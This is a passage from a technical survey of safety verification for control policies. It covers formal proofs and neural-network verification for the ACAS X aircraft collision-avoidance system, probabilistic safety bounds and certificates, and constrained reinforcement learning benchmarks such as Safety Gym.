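The intruder is in the safe region if, for every t ≥ 0, either |r − wt| > 500 or h < m(t) − 100. For descend advisories, the vertical condition is mirrored. If the pilot reacts late, the minimal path m(t) first curves opposite to the advised direction, at an assumed worst-case acceleration of g/3, until she begins to comply. The formula describes a head-on encounter, but under the straight-line assumption, every other angle of approach reduces to a head-on encounter with a radius smaller than 500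 feet.

To prove that these regions are safe, the team used differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. A formula p → [α] q means that if p holds at the start, then q holds after every possible run of the program α. Here p means that the intruder is in the safe region of the first advisory, and q means that there is no near-collision. The program α is a loop in which the system keeps its advisory or chooses another whose safe region contains the intruder, the pilot picks any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move according to differential equations. The researchers proved the formula in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for this logic. The result covers infinitely many flight paths, which no set of simulations can do. The formula doesn't refer to the ACAS X table, so the result also applies to later versions.

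The condition "for every t" is awkward to check billions of times, so Jeannin and colleagues derived inequalities without t and proved in KeYmaera that they describe the same region. With these inequalities, checking one table entry takes only simple arithmetic.

### Comparing the regions with the table

Jeannin and colleagues examined a version of ACAS X called run 13, whose table has two parts. A timing table estimates τ from the horizontal distance, speed and angle, and a logic table holds the scores. Together the two parts define 648,591,384,375 grid points, and the researchers checked the advisory at every one.

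| Pilot's response | Counterexamples | Share of grid points |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 15,160,434,734 | 2.3% |
| Immediate | 15,639,730,729 | 2.4% |

A grid point is a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the safety condition but another available advisory passes. The remaining 97.7% or so of points are not all safe, because they include "unresolvable" states, in which no advisory passes. This happens, for example, when two aircraft are head-on at the same height and too close to manoeuvre.

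The slower pilot has fewer counterexamples because a state counts as one only if it has a workable alternative, and delay leaves fewer such states. This doesn't make delay safer. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) separately counted the states with no workable alternative in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. Under one set of assumptions about acceleration, the number of these states rose from 10.4 billion to 11.6 billion as the delay went from zero to three seconds.

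The 2.3% figure is a share of grid points, not the chance of bad advice in flight. The grid points are not a sample of real encounters, and on some scales they are closer together where the danger is greater. The share also depends on which states one counts. The 2016 paper restricts this check to about 196 billion states that follow "clear of conflict" and finds about 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%.

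### "Do not climb"

In one of the published counterexamples, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and the horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, or 50 feet per second, and the intruder is descending at the same rate. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, slowing her climb at g/4, she levels off after about six seconds, 155 feet above her starting height. The heights below are in feet above that starting height.

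| Seconds | Horizontal gap (ft) | Intruder | Own aircraft, no advisory | Own aircraft, "do not climb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1,840 | 600 | 600 | 155 |
| 19.4 | 500 | 228 | 972 | 155 |
| 22.2 | 0 | 89 | 1,111 | 155 |

Without an advisory, the two aircraft pass through the same height after 12 seconds, when they are 1,840 feet apart horizontally. By the time the horizontal gap is down to 500 feet, the own aircraft is more than 700 feet above the intruder. With the advisory, the vertical gap at that moment is about 70 feet, which is a near-collision. "Maintain climb" would have passed the safety condition, since it keeps the aircraft on or above the path it follows without an advisory.

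After inspecting the table, the researchers traced the advisory largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing. The table's only information about the horizontal situation is τ, so it can return an advisory that would be right at a different moment. If the estimate had put the closest approach at 12 seconds instead of 22, levelling off would have been sensible, because at 12 seconds the aircraft are at the same height without an advisory and 445 feet apart vertically with one.

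The development team began improving the timing estimates as a result. Theorem proving may not have been the only way to find the problem. The 2016 paper describes a similar "do not climb" case with different starting values and says the ACAS X team had found that behaviour independently in simulation.

### Advice that can be revised

A counterexample in this comparison is a case where a safer advisory existed, assuming that both aircraft fly straight and the pilot follows the first advisory forever. But ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second. Its engineers told the researchers that the test was too strict for their purposes, because the system often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. When the researchers turned many counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, later advisories resolved many of them.

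Jeannin and colleagues responded with a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The remaining cases are more worrying because, under the proved conditions, no later advisory can correct them. In one, the own aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 300 feet above, is descending faster. The table's advisory is "maintain descent". By the time the pilot could act on a second advisory, even the strongest one, a descent at 2,500 feet per minute, would not let her avoid the intruder. An initial "do not descend" would have left her a way to avoid it.

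Even a safeable counterexample doesn't prove that a collision would follow, because the theorems show only that the conditions are sufficient for safety. For example, the original condition rejects a climb advisory when the intruder is higher, exactly 500 feet away and moving further off, although a near-collision would require infinite acceleration. The safeable condition is too strict in another way, because it requires one follow-up advisory that works for every path the pilot might take first, whereas ACAS X can choose the follow-up after the pilot has taken a path.

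Other simplifications could make the comparison miss real dangers. It assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, an intruder that never turns, and no online costs. It also covers only the grid points. Interpolation between these points can make an advisory the best choice even if it isn't the best at any of the surrounding points, so a block of states may contain unsafe advice even when the advice at every corner is safe.

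### Three ways to add the safe regions

A hard requirement cannot cover every encounter, because no policy can avoid a near-collision from the unresolvable states. The proof supports a conditional requirement that ACAS X give a provably safe advisory whenever one exists. Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the development team three ways to build this requirement into the system.

- **A prohibitive score inside the MDP.** The designers would recompute the table with a very high cost for any advisory outside its safe region. Dynamic programming would then take the restriction into account from the start and could steer away from states in which no safe advisory remains. The paper leaves open how large the cost should be.
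- **A check in flight.** A separate component would test the chosen advisory against the safe regions and replace it if necessary. The model for this is ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer for validating verified models at run time. It offers strong guarantees as long as the assumptions of the flight model hold, but it adds another decision-making part to the system.
- **An added online cost.** ACAS X already adjusts its scores in flight to take account of the ground and other equipped aircraft, so another adjustment would fit easily. The designers would still have to choose its size and find out how it interacts with the others.

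The first and third are penalties, and the second is a shield. The second and third are easier to add to a finished table, but the table's scores were computed as if the system could choose any advisory later on. Once a filter or a new online cost removes some of those choices, the scores are no longer accurate, and the best-scoring advisory that remains may not be the best under the new rules unless the table is recomputed.

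### Intruders that manoeuvre

Real intruders turn, climb and descend, sometimes because their pilots are trying to avoid the same collision. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treat the encounter as a hybrid game, in which two players make independent decisions while both aircraft move continuously. The intruder can change its vertical acceleration any number of times, as long as the acceleration stays within a limit c. Using differential game logic, which extends the earlier logic, they prove that a pilot who starts in a safe region has a strategy for avoiding a near-collision whatever the intruder does within that limit.

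For a climb advisory, the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4 + c, where c is the intruder's maximum upward acceleration, until she reaches the advised climb rate relative to the intruder. From then on she accelerates at c. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards as hard as it can, her initial acceleration relative to it is g/4, as in the earlier case where the intruder flew straight, so the same safe region applies. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot has to prepare for the worst case throughout.

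The game proof requires the own aircraft to be able to out-accelerate the intruder. If the intruder can accelerate at g/4, the own aircraft needs g/2. The 2015 proof covers every pilot who complies with the advisory, while the game proof shows only that some choice of acceleration is safe. A pilot who complies at the usual g/4 may therefore not be safe against an intruder that manoeuvres.

The proofs become much longer as the model becomes more realistic. The simplest, for a straight-flying intruder and a single advisory, has 163 steps and takes 18 seconds to check. The proof for vertical manoeuvres and revisable advisories has 2,782 steps and takes about 23 minutes. Another model allows the intruder to change the horizontal closing speed, but covers only advisories that the pilot follows indefinitely.

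### Testing and approval

Approval depends heavily on simulation and flight tests. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers built statistical models of encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, and used the models to generate test cases. A standard safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Unlike the proofs, simulation can estimate this ratio, but if a near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters.

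Tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating evaluation and adjustment. During development of the airliner version, ACAS Xa, test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems. A later nine-month evaluation in ordinary flights across the United States led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft. Katz and colleagues say formal methods complement this work because the methods cover all possible outcomes under stated assumptions.

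When Katz and colleagues wrote their 2025 review, ACAS Xa had an industry standard, DO-385A, and a technical standard order from the US Federal Aviation Administration, TSO-C219, which sets out how to build compliant equipment. They expected TCAS, which regulators still required on large aircraft, to remain in use well after ACAS X arrives. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. TCAS performed as intended, but Katz and colleagues take the accident as evidence of the need for ACAS Xr, which extends collision avoidance to helicopters.

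## Neural-network collision avoidance

The neural networks that approximate the ACAS X score tables are far smaller than the tables. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, they take up less than 3 MB instead of more than 2 GB. They are also harder to check. Jeannin and colleagues could check the airliner table entry by entry, but a network gives advice for every combination of distances and speeds, including the infinitely many between its training points.

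A network's advice can be acceptable for every input in a given region, such as all positions with the intruder straight ahead, and still fail to keep the aircraft apart when a pilot follows it second after second. For example, the network can give a series of individually sensible advisories (climb, descend, climb again) that together keep the aircraft at the intruder's height.

### Searching a region for bad advice

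These networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero otherwise (the unit is off). If one knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear function, and linear programming could quickly determine whether any input in the region leads to bad advice. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2^300 on-off combinations.

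*Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm of the same name that avoids trying most of them. The algorithm searches for an input that breaks the required property, and temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. In the paper's small example, a single input x feeds two units, which receive x and −x, and the network outputs the sum of the two units. The algorithm searches for an x between 0 and 1 that produces an output of at least 0.5.

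Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, then raises the first unit's output to 0.5 to match. That unit's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, which makes x = 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. All the values are now consistent, so x = 0.5 is the answer. This example did not require Reluplex to handle the on and off cases separately. It splits a unit into those cases only when repairs to that unit keep failing, five times in this implementation. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the rest often had only one possible setting.

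If the search succeeds, it returns a counterexample. If it runs out of cases, the property holds throughout the region. The problem is NP-complete, so some networks may still take exponential time. The researchers tested ten properties on 45 ACAS Xu networks, including these four:

| Situation | Required advice | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead | never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds on all | 8 hours |
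| Intruder distant and much slower | "clear of conflict" scores below a set cost | 45 | holds on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| Large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that it was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder, whereas the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

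A "holds" result is not quite a mathematical proof, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors the rounding error, but the *Reluplex* paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Requirements derived from the flight path

People had to devise those ten properties. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call them sanity checks, because a network could satisfy them all and still let two aircraft collide. One alternative is to use the equations of motion to work out what the network must never advise.

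*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) uses the "safeable" condition from the work on the ACAS X table, which allows for later corrections. If a network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in the safeable region never causes a near-collision, as long as the flight model holds. Verifying single advisories would then be enough to verify whole encounters that start in that region.

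The researchers tested nine networks of 270 units each, trained on VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source policy modelled on an early airliner version of ACAS X. Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, but the safeable regions have curved boundaries because the aircraft accelerate, so they replaced the curves with short line segments, placed so that the unsafe region could only grow. They also divided the climb rates into 100 ranges and cut each region into thin slices of time. VerticalCAS doesn't receive the closing speed as an input, so they assumed the worst case, in which an intruder that comes within 500 feet horizontally may stay there.

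This produced 42,032 searches, which took 11 hours on nine processor threads. Just over 9% of them found a counterexample, for a total of 3,957, and about two-thirds of the counterexamples were cases of "clear of conflict". Each search stops at its first counterexample, so the total is the number of slices that contain some bad advice and doesn't measure how much of each slice is bad.

Better training could not remove all of these counterexamples. At some points the region where climbing is unsafe touches the region where descending is unsafe, and no other advisory is safeable nearby. To pass verification, the network would have to switch from "climb" to "descend" at exactly that point, but a trained approximation will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues propose leaving out states where only one advisory is safeable, which gives the network some room to switch. That would remove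 many counterexamples, but the original guarantee would no longer cover those states.

### An adversary in every cell

The safeable check doesn't use probabilities, so it can't measure how likely a collision is when pilots react late or intruders manoeuvre. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) calculates an upper limit on that probability. Its networks are also based on VerticalCAS and have five hidden layers of 25 units each.

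1. Start with a single cell that covers the whole state space, and use a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give somewhere inside it. If there is more than one, cut the cell into smaller ones and repeat, down to a minimum size.
2. For each remaining cell, each advisory on its list and each random outcome in the flight model, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later. These positions may overlap several cells.
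3. Let an adversary choose any advisory on the cell's list and, for each random outcome, the most dangerous of the overlapping cells.
4. Give cells that contain near-collisions the value 1 and all others 0. Then update every other cell repeatedly with the adversary's worst choice, as in the calculation of the grid robot's highest risk.

The lists of advisories form a permissive strategy, and the real network is one of the policies it allows. The adversary's collision probability therefore can't be lower than the network's.

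The researchers explain the method with an agent in a slippery world that has a pit in the middle. The agent moves one unit in its chosen direction with probability 0.7, and one unit in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Suppose a cell lies to the left of the pit, and the verification tool finds that the network could choose either "up" or "right" there. Each possible move can end in one of two neighbouring cells, for which the calculation has arrived at these made-up risks of falling into the pit:

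| Actual move | Risk if it ends in the left-hand cell | Risk if it ends in the right-hand cell |
|---|---|---|
| up | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| right | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| down | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| left | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The adversary always picks the right-hand cell. Choosing "up" then has a risk of 0.7 · 0.10 + 0.1 · (0.50 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.125, and choosing "right" has a risk of 0.7 · 0.50 + 0.1 · (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.365. The cell's value is the larger risk, 0.365, even if the network chooses "right" only in one tiny corner of the cell.

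The cell can then be cut down the middle. If the network always chooses "up" in the left half, and every move from there ends in the left-hand neighbour, the risk for that half is 0.7 · 0.02 + 0.1 · (0.30 + 0.01 + 0.00) = 0.045. Ruling out "right" alone would have lowered the risk only from 0.365 to 0.125. The rest of the improvement comes from knowing more precisely where the agent lands. The right half stays at 0.365 until further cuts separate its "up" points from its "right" points.

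### From a useless bound to a useful one

In a two-dimensional aircraft test with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, splitting only the cells where the network's advice varied gave an upper bound of 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Katz and colleagues then also split cells during the calculation, whenever the neighbouring cells that a single outcome could reach differed in risk by more than a set threshold. The bounds below apply 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

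| Threshold for cutting a cell | Cells | Time | Bound on near-collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no such cuts | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, with further cuts where advisories differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same network, so the bound fell from 100% to under 3% because the adversary had less and less freedom. Making every cell small would have required 236 million cells.

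Solving the full problem, which allows any intruder climb rate, took about ten days on nine processor cores. The highest probability bound for any starting cell was 0.0605, with both aircraft descending fast and the intruder about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, it was 0.0473. These bounds are a poor guide to the risk in ordinary traffic because the flight model is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that after an alert, pilots respond a second late and accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time. In the cases the researchers plotted, the original table had only slightly lower probabilities under the same model, so replacing it with a network seems to have added little risk.

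The work grows quickly with the number of inputs. A cell with four dimensions has 16 corners, and one with twenty has more than a million. In 2021 the researchers wrote that verification tools worked best on small ReLU networks, and that their own method would not scale well to controllers that take images as input.

### How much can testing show?

Simulation takes much less work. If each run fails with probability p, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So n runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n.

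Fifty clean runs give a bound of 0.06, about the same as the bound from ten days of model checking. But the test bound only covers encounters drawn in the same way as those fifty, whereas the model-checking bound holds for the worst starting state among millions of cells. Testing each cell separately would take fifty runs per cell, and a cell whose true risk is just above 6% would still have nearly a 5% chance of passing. Many acceptable cells would also fail, since a cell with a true risk of 4% would pass only about 13% of the time.

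*Reluplex* mentions that an earlier certification approach used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had ended in a near-collision, the upper bound on the probability of one per encounter would be two in a million. Bounding that probability at one in a billion would take three billion runs without a near-collision, and the count would restart whenever someone retrained the network. No number of runs can prove that the network meets a requirement in every case.

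Simulated tests and model checking share a weakness because both depend on the same model of pilots and intruders. Flight tests don't depend on that model, but there are far too few of them to estimate such small probabilities.

### Building only the states a policy reaches

A network is simpler to check when the states are discrete. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects reinforcement learning with the model checker Storm. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the network to get its action, adds only the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state. This produces the policy's induced chain without building the rest of the MDP. In a taxi environment, the trained policy reaches 252 of the full MDP's 8,576 states.

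The savings are smaller when a policy reaches a large part of the state space. In a task where an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model has 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The trained policy still reached a million states, but with only 29 million transitions. The check finished in under an hour on this grid, but checking failed on a 12 × 12 grid.

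COOL-MC only evaluates the network and never analyses its units, so the network's size and architecture hardly matter. But this means the guarantee covers only the listed states, not the points between them. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a model of intensive-care treatment with a few hundred states. That model is small enough to check in full, but the paper notes that larger ones won't be, and that building only the reachable part then becomes the tool's main advantage.

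### Certificates that fall on average

Another approach is to find a function V that bounds the risk without calculating it for each state. V must be at least 0 everywhere, at most 1 at the start, and at least β in every unsafe state. Until the run reaches an unsafe state, the expected value of V at the next state must never exceed its current value. The values of V along a run then form a supermartingale, and V is a certificate that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1/β.

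In the proof, each run stops when it becomes unsafe. The average of V over all runs starts at 1 or less and never rises. If a fraction q of runs becomes unsafe, those runs alone contribute at least qβ to the average, so qβ ≤ 1.

For the grid robot that goes south from its start square, a simple certificate is the function V that equals 1 at the start, 10 at the hazard and 0 everywhere else. Going south leads to the hazard with probability 0.1, so the average next value is 0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 0 = 1, which is no higher than the value at the start. The certificate proves that the risk is at most 1/10, which is the exact risk here. In general, the bound may be loose.

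A robot that never moves would also satisfy these conditions, so certificates for reaching a goal safely require V to fall on average until the robot gets there. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves that under such conditions, with probability 1, V settles either at 0, meaning the system has reached its target safely, or at or above a fixed danger level. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a version for systems that move continuously under random disturbances, where the probability of reaching the goal safely is at least 1 − 1/β. It aims to train the controller and its certificate together.

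Finding V by hand is difficult for a neural policy. According to *VeRecycle* (2025), the best current methods train a second neural network to serve as V. A verifier searches for states where the conditions fail, and training continues with those counterexamples until the verifier finds none. Checking the conditions over a continuous space is itself a verification problem, and it is still difficult when the space has many dimensions. If the search for V fails, the policy may still be safe.

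### When the proof fails

A proof can fail because the network is dangerous or only because the analysis is too coarse. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, by Irfan, Julian and colleagues, gives an example of the second case. It uses a method from Julian and Kochenderfer that divides the state space into cells, ignores probabilities and finds every cell the aircraft could reach. The system is safe if none of those cells contains a near-collision. The result was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells, but with 34.6 million the method proved that the same networks keep the aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reach the same height.

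The proof assumed constant speeds, an intruder that never turns and an aircraft that turns at exactly the advised rate. When Irfan and colleagues allowed the turn rates to vary by 0.2 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance fell to 475 feet, below the required 500. The shortfall might reflect a real danger, or the analysis might have overestimated where the aircraft can go. Repeating the analysis with finer cells might show which.

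The networks also show that checking agreement with the table and checking safety can give very different results. In a sample of input regions where the table gives the same advice throughout, one network matched that advice in only 67% of the volume, although the median network matched it in 99.7%. The differing advice still never led to a near-collision under the assumptions of the proof.

In other cases, the failure points to behaviour that designers can change. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a set of VerticalCAS networks safe against an intruder in level flight, but the proof broke down when they allowed pilots a delay of up to three seconds. Suppose the intruder is slightly higher and the network advises a descent. A pilot still following an earlier advisory climbs past the intruder, at which point the network switches to "climb", and the late response to "descend" brings the aircraft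 back down. The researchers added a rule that continues the current advisory when the network would reverse a second time, and with this rule the proof succeeded. (Shields are another way to correct a policy's actions at run time.)

For HorizontalCAS, a companion system that advises turns, the researchers changed the network instead. The original proof failed as soon as the turn rates could vary slightly, so they reduced the penalty for alerts, recomputed the table and trained new networks. These networks tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted pilots more often. The verification also had to start over, because retraining can change the advice in any cell. Checking every cell takes 14.8 billion queries to the verification tool and 227 hours of processor time.

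## Expected-cost limits in Safety Gym

The standard way to add safety within reinforcement learning is to give the agent a second cost and a budget for it. In a constrained MDP, the agent minimises one expected cost, J, while keeping another, J_C, at or below a budget d. The delivery robot's linear program was a small example, with the collision probability as the second cost and a budget of 0.10. Linear programming also solves larger constrained MDPs, provided the model is finite and known. A walking robot has too many states for that, and its designers seldom know the probabilities, so researchers train a neural network and adjust it until the second cost fits the budget. (Most of the work below maximises a reward, which is the same as minimising a cost with the sign reversed.)

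### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a penalty with a variable weight λ, called the multiplier:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) + λ · (J_C(π) − d).

If a policy π exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and a large λ can make the total as bad as one likes. If the policy is within budget, the total is highest at λ = 0, where only J counts. In practice the learner alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ from the measured cost:

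λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C − d)).

Suppose the budget is 25, α is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. If the latest batch of runs has an average cost of 60, the new λ is 0.5 + 0.01 · 35 = 0.85. If the next batch averages 20, λ falls to 0.80. The designer chooses the budget instead of a fixed penalty weight, and the algorithm adjusts the weight λ during training.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues point out that policies may exceed the budget during training, because only the policy at convergence has to satisfy it. For the delivery robot, training can also fail to converge. Suppose the robot always takes the route with the lowest total and α is 10. At λ = 44.5 it takes the yard, whose risk is 0.10 over budget, so λ rises to 45.5. It then takes the ring road, λ falls back to 44.5, and the cycle repeats. The average risk over time is the permitted 0.10, but half the policies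 have a risk of 0.20.

The multiplier can also rise too slowly. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. It stayed roughly within the cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose too fast for the multiplier to compensate. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter.

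### Where constrained policy optimisation loses its guarantee

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy within the cost limit during training. The learner must therefore predict a new policy's cost from data gathered with the old one. It estimates how much each action raises or lowers the expected future cost, relative to the old policy's average in that state. It then averages these differences over the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visited. The prediction would be exact if both policies visited the same states.

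The paper proves an upper limit on the prediction error, which grows with the difference between the two policies. If the learner adds this limit to the predicted cost and accepts only policies whose sum is at most d, every policy stays within budget, as long as the first one did. The reward never falls either. But when the discount factor γ is close to 1, the error limit is so large that the policy can hardly change. CPO replaces this update with one that learns faster, and several approximations weaken the guarantee:

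1. **A cap on change.** CPO drops the error limit and only caps the average difference between the old and new policies at δ, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The cost can then exceed d by up to √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest change in expected future cost that one step of the new policy causes in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound excludes nothing.
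2. **Straight lines for curves.** CPO treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters. Suppose the cost is now 24 and rises at a rate of 0.5 per unit of change. The linear estimate permits a change of 2 before the cost reaches 25. If the true cost is 24 + 0.5x + 0.4x², a change of 2 gives 26.6.
3. **Sampled runs.** CPO estimates all these quantities from a limited number of runs. Before accepting an update, it checks the predicted cost and shrinks the step if necessary, but this check relies on the same samples.
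4. **Recovery steps.** If errors have pushed the policy so far over budget that no permitted step appears to bring it back, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost fastest. Until that works, the agent continues to exceed the limit.

Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In their experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit, and the Lagrangian method exceeded it more often.

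### Robots among hazards

A larger comparison two years later reversed that ranking. OpenAI's release note for *Safety Gym* (2019) presents a set of simulated environments for measuring whether agents respect safety limits while they train. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the 18 environments with safety costs. These environments combine three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reach a goal, press the right button, push a box to a goal) and two densities of obstacles. The obstacles include dangerous patches of floor, fragile vases and moving "gremlins", and their layout changes every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact costs 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the researchers set the cost budget at 25.

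They tested PPO and TRPO, two standard methods without a safety limit, along with a Lagrangian version of each and CPO. The table averages the results over all 18 environments, with PPO's scores set to 1. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's average cost exceeds 25. "Cost in training" is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess cost | Cost in training |
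|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit but lost most of the reward. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost nothing, although PPO without a limit learned to walk and do the tasks. CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every environment, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. They tuned the algorithms by hand, used only three training runs per environment, and left out CPO's learned safety margin, so the ranking isn't conclusive.

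An agent could stay within the limit throughout training and still take 250,000 unsafe steps, because a training run for the point robot lasts 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and the limit allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Ray and colleagues note that learners of this kind, which have no model of their environment and don't reuse old data, have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

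### The same budget in 2026

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the main successor to Safety Gym. Much of the field has kept the budget of 25, which *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still calls the commonly used value. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, in a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster. Each of the benchmark's eight tasks has three levels of difficulty. In one task, a spider-like robot has to keep one more leg off the ground at each successive level.

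Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods for 500 million steps per run, usually with ten runs per setting. No method was best across all tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. Other recent comparisons also report trouble with the older methods. In *SteinGate* (2026), the Lagrangian methods stayed above the cost limit. In *SGPC* (2026), a Lagrangian variant averaged a cost of 8.7 on a navigation task with a limit of 15, but the reported spread was ±15.9. Both papers propose a rival method, so their results call for some caution. *CRAX* proposes no new algorithm and still found no clear winner.

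### What an average of 25 permits

All these results concern an average. Here are three policies for a 1,000-step episode in which each unsafe step costs 1:

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 25 | 100% |
| Unsafe throughout 1 episode in 40, otherwise clean | 1,000/40 = 25 | 2.5% |
| Unsafe throughout 3 episodes in 100, otherwise clean | 30 | 3% |

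The first two policies meet the budget exactly and the third exceeds it, although the first has a violation in every episode and the third in only 3%. If the cost also reflects severity, a policy that causes a disaster with a cost of 25,000 units in one episode per thousand meets the same budget. A policy that passes the Safety Gym test may therefore touch a vase in every episode or, very rarely, cause a disaster.

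Ray and colleagues mention alternatives that distinguish these cases. One limits the probability that an episode's total cost reaches some level. Another, conditional value at risk, is the average cost of only the worst episodes. Over the worst 2.5% of episodes, the average is 25 for the first policy and 1,000 for the second.

The ambiguity comes from the choice of cost, though, and a constrained MDP can express a limit on risk exactly. Suppose the cost is 1 when the agent first enters an unsafe state and 0 at every other step. An episode's total cost is then 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of a violation, and a budget of 0.10 limits that probability to 10%. The costs must be undiscounted, because discounting would make later violations count for less. The state must also record whether the agent has already been unsafe, which takes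 one bit, as with the monitor for the grid robot's wet paint.

### Measuring the cost and choosing the budget

A correctly stated budget doesn't guarantee that the trained policy meets it. In Safety Gym, training updates the point and car robots' policies after every 30 episodes. The policy that is unsafe throughout one episode in 40 has a true expected cost of 25, but the chance that 30 episodes contain no unsafe one is 0.975³⁰, or about 47%. In that case the measured cost is 0 and a Lagrangian learner lowers its multiplier. If one episode is unsafe, the measured cost is 33, which is over budget.

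Larger tests reduce this error but do not remove it. *CRAX* evaluates each final policy over 128 episodes. Even if none of those episodes contained a violation, the 3/n rule from the collision-avoidance tests would only bound the risk of a violation at about 2.3% per episode.

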